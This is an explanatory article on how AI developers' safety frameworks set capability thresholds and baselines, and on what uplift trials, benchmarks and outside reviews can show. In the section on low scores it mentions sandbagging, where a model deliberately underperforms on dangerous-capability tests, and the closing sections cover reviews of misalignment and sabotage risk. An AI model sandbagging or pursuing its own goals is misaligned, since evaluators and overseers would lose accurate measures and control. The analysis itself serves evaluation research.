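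The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes precautions. The definition doesn't specify a baseline for "heightened", which leaves more to the company's judgement. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

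Thresholds for AI research need baselines too, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | Novices | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated |
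| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Anthropic's research staff | Progress without significant help from AI |

Even with a clear baseline, a threshold can be vague about how many people the model has to help. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices, or ten in 100,000, or it could mean enabling all of them.

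### A fixed baseline or a moving one

An evaluation in 2026 can usefully compare a model with the tools of 2021, even though attackers by then have newer ones, because comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total change. If ten releases in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by 10 percent of its previous value, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply that chance by about 2.6.

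A fixed baseline, by contrast, overstates what a developer could achieve by withholding one model. Suppose 4% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 9% with AI models that anyone can already download, and 10% with a new model. Success is two and a half times as likely with the new model as with the 2021 tools. But withholding the new model would only lower the success rate from 10% to 9%, because novices could still use the downloadable models.

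A government that wants to know how much the danger has grown needs the first comparison. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both, but the second is easy to abuse. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, each can truthfully argue that its model adds nothing to what the other will provide. Both then release without precautions, and the danger rises by the full amount that one model would add by itself.

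Anthropic cites this interdependence as a reason for separating its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but it makes the strictest precautions in the policy depend on what competitors do.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks chosen to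 resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

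The pooled estimate depends on a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so it uses the tasks with many successes to adjust the estimates for those with few. For the three core tasks combined, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32. Pooling tasks this way is a reasonable use of scarce data, but it will be less convincing to anyone who thinks AI helps with easy tasks and fails on hard ones.

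The researchers had picked these AI models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including some where leading models outperform experts. One reason the scores didn't carry over may be that experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave incorrect technical details, and participants with AI requested the right materials about as often as those without. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a video.

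Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. However, on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more didn't do better. During the study, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What nine completions can rule out

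The trial was designed for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With only nine completions in total, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

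But the trial rules out a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 40%, about 31 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. Under these conditions, the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

The pooled estimate supports a similar conclusion, since it implies a roughly one-in-eight chance that AI at least doubles the success rate on a typical task. A company choosing office software could ignore that chance, but it could be enough to justify precautions for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

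The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. They had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Current models are far more capable and can carry out long tasks by themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

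### Control groups that already know AI

Control groups without AI are getting harder to find. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries on search pages as well as chatbots, and four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI to help study. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions.

Blocking AI websites for a trial's control group can't remove what its members have already learned from AI. Suppose 6% of people would succeed at a task if they had never used AI, and 12% would succeed with it. If a third of the control group has already got the full benefit from earlier use, 8% of that group will succeed. The measured gain will then be 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

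A comparison with the internet of 2025 therefore can't recreate the tools of 2021, the baseline that OpenAI's threshold requires. It also can't show what a new model adds to existing ones, because the control group isn't allowed to use any AI models. Adding a third group with an older, freely downloadable model would solve the second problem but would require more participants.

The models can also change during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version the same throughout, but Hong and colleagues gave participants access to new models as they came out, which is the access a real attacker would have.

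### What "uplift" means and what reports leave out

*Principles and Guidelines* also describes conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, uses it for studies of how AI could help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which don't involve people. The word also implies a gain, but an effect can be negative, as the observed effect on the core tasks was in the biology trial.

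These differences can make the same evidence seem to support opposite conclusions. One company could summarise the biology trial as "no significant uplift" and another as "1.4-fold uplift", and both would be accurate. A reader would need the outcome, the baseline and the interval to see that both summaries describe the same study.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts. Developers would report which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability, which would rule it out, and whether safety measures were active during the test. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions may get a low score even though it can answer them correctly. Developers would also report how people performed on the same test and how long they themselves had to interpret the results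 before deployment.

The main standard doesn't cover trials with people, although an appendix has preliminary guidance on them. It also concerns only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still describe a poor test. But a developer who had to state in advance which score would rule out a danger would find it harder to explain away a high score.

### Testing a hypothesis or describing what people do

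Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur about a quarter of the time.

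Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed records of where people get stuck and how they use the AI. In their pilot, for example, participants lost time reading o1's long answers. An earlier version of ChatGPT they tried often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

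*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite position. For new claims about cause and effect, it sets a significance level of 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group at the usual level and about 540 at the stricter one. If the larger trial were as long as the one by Hong and colleagues, more than 1,000 people would each spend up to 156 hours in a laboratory.

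Few organisations could run such a trial before every release, so a strict significance test would nearly always end without a finding. But description alone can't show how much AI helps, because some people would have got past the same obstacles without it. A randomised study that measures each step can both describe the obstacles and estimate how much AI helps. In the biology trial, the results for the 22 steps were more informative than the nine completions.

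The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If most of the control group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate much, so Romero-Severson and colleagues want a procedure that hardly anyone can complete without it. In the biology trial, however, the core tasks were too hard for almost everyone. One solution is to let people attempt each part even if they failed the previous one. At Los Alamos, experts helped participants who were stuck so that they could continue. This produced more data on the later parts, but an attacker working alone wouldn't have had that help.

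### Rare actors and systems that act alone

Even a perfect trial with novices would measure only the average effect on novices, who may account for little of the risk. In the invented example below, a model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed in an attack and makes a few skilled people three times as likely to succeed.

| | People who try | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Added successful attacks, on average |
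|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0014% | 0.04 |
| Skilled people | 10 | 2% | 6% | 0.40 |

The ten skilled people account for about 90% of the added risk, and a trial with novices would not measure any of that share. Skilled people might gain more from AI than novices because they can recognise its mistakes and ask better questions, or less because they already know much of what it would tell them. Hong and colleagues cite research in which AI sped up the work of trained scientists, so the first possibility is worth taking seriously.

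A study may also miss the rare novices whom a model would enable to do something catastrophic. If one novice in 1,000 were like this, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including at least one. A study would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance. Even then, researchers might not be able to tell whether that person would have succeeded without AI.

Trials with people are even less relevant when the system acts by itself. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". A technical test, such as whether the model can break into a test network, is then much closer to the real danger, because there is no user who might misunderstand the model's advice. A baseline still matters, since criminals or other AI systems might find the same flaws anyway, and defenders might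 fix them first.

### Low scores and costly misses

A developer can reasonably act on weak evidence when missing a danger could be catastrophic. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 99 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Under the odds weighting used in net benefit, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is at least 1%.

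Now suppose experts believe there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer would add safeguards even without a test, so a worrying score wouldn't change the decision. A reassuring score could change it, but only if the test rarely misses a dangerous model. The table is for a test that wrongly flags 20% of harmless models.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a reassuring score | Decision |
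|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.9% | Keep the safeguards |
| 80% | 1.3% | Keep the safeguards |
| 90% | 0.7% | Release without them |

Benchmarks can help rule danger out, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure probably can't guide a novice through it. High scores don't establish danger, since a model may answer every question and still be little help in a laboratory, as in the biology trial. OpenAI likewise says in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a new capability level but can't establish that a model has reached it.

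Benchmarks are also useful for early warning because they are easy enough to run on every model. If scores are rising quickly, a developer can prepare safeguards or start a slower trial before models become dangerous.

The test's role would be reversed if an unguarded dangerous model were only nine times as bad as unnecessary safeguards. The threshold for adding safeguards would then be a 10% chance of danger. At a 5% chance, the developer would release the model without safeguards unless the test gave a worrying score. Such a score, on a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, would raise the chance to 19%. The frameworks don't specify how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so outsiders can't work out which results should matter.

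A low score is reassuring only if the model showed what it can do. Better instructions or tools might have raised the score, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower limit on a model's abilities. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Either problem makes the test miss more of the dangerous models, and in the example above, the test becomes useless once it catches fewer than about 85% of them.

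Low scores are also becoming rarer. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it used at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For this reason, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response when a test can no longer clearly rule out a capability.

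### When a result changes the developer's plans

An evaluation is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. OpenAI already treats all three of its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk. Another trial with novices couldn't move them into that category, but it could support relaxing the safeguards or help improve them.

OpenAI's tests of its Astra model affected its training plans. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Before reaching that conclusion, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model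 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the evaluation, because OpenAI had also just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it gives both events as reasons for slowing down. Some pauses began immediately after the incident. A change in monitoring is easier to attribute to the evaluation. Once OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical capabilities, it extended its monitoring from training and testing to all use of the model with tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run a model, so OpenAI probably would have decided differently without the evaluation.

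An evaluation could also stop a release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in October, but the model does badly in alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as the developer intends. The developer drops the model and releases a successor in November instead.

Such tests examine the model's own behaviour, so the help an attacker could get elsewhere is irrelevant. The alternative to cancelling the October release is going ahead with it, so the benefit of cancelling depends on how much better the successor behaves and on what the first model would have done in the weeks before the successor was ready.

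In a filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. Anthropic based the announcement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report assessed a single model and the announcement concerned where the company's research is heading.

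Counting expected progress lets a company take precautions before the danger arrives, but outsiders have to trust its forecast because they can test only current models. Anthropic's recognition may also have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced it.

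Anthropic's policy attaches several measures to this threshold, including ambitious security projects, central records of all critical AI development work and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and METR had reviewed a risk report by October, so the November announcement can't have caused either. It may, however, make such measures harder to abandon.

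METR's October review covered another part of the same risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

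Anthropic's next decision depends more on why the risk is low than on the conclusion that it is low. A more capable model might be acceptable with the same safeguards if those safeguards were keeping the risk low. But if the risk were low because the models were limited, each improvement would weaken the argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic would need new evidence before relying on a stronger model.

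The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't remove anything. The review came out on October 20, three months after the date it assessed, so it couldn't affect how Anthropic used those models in the meantime.
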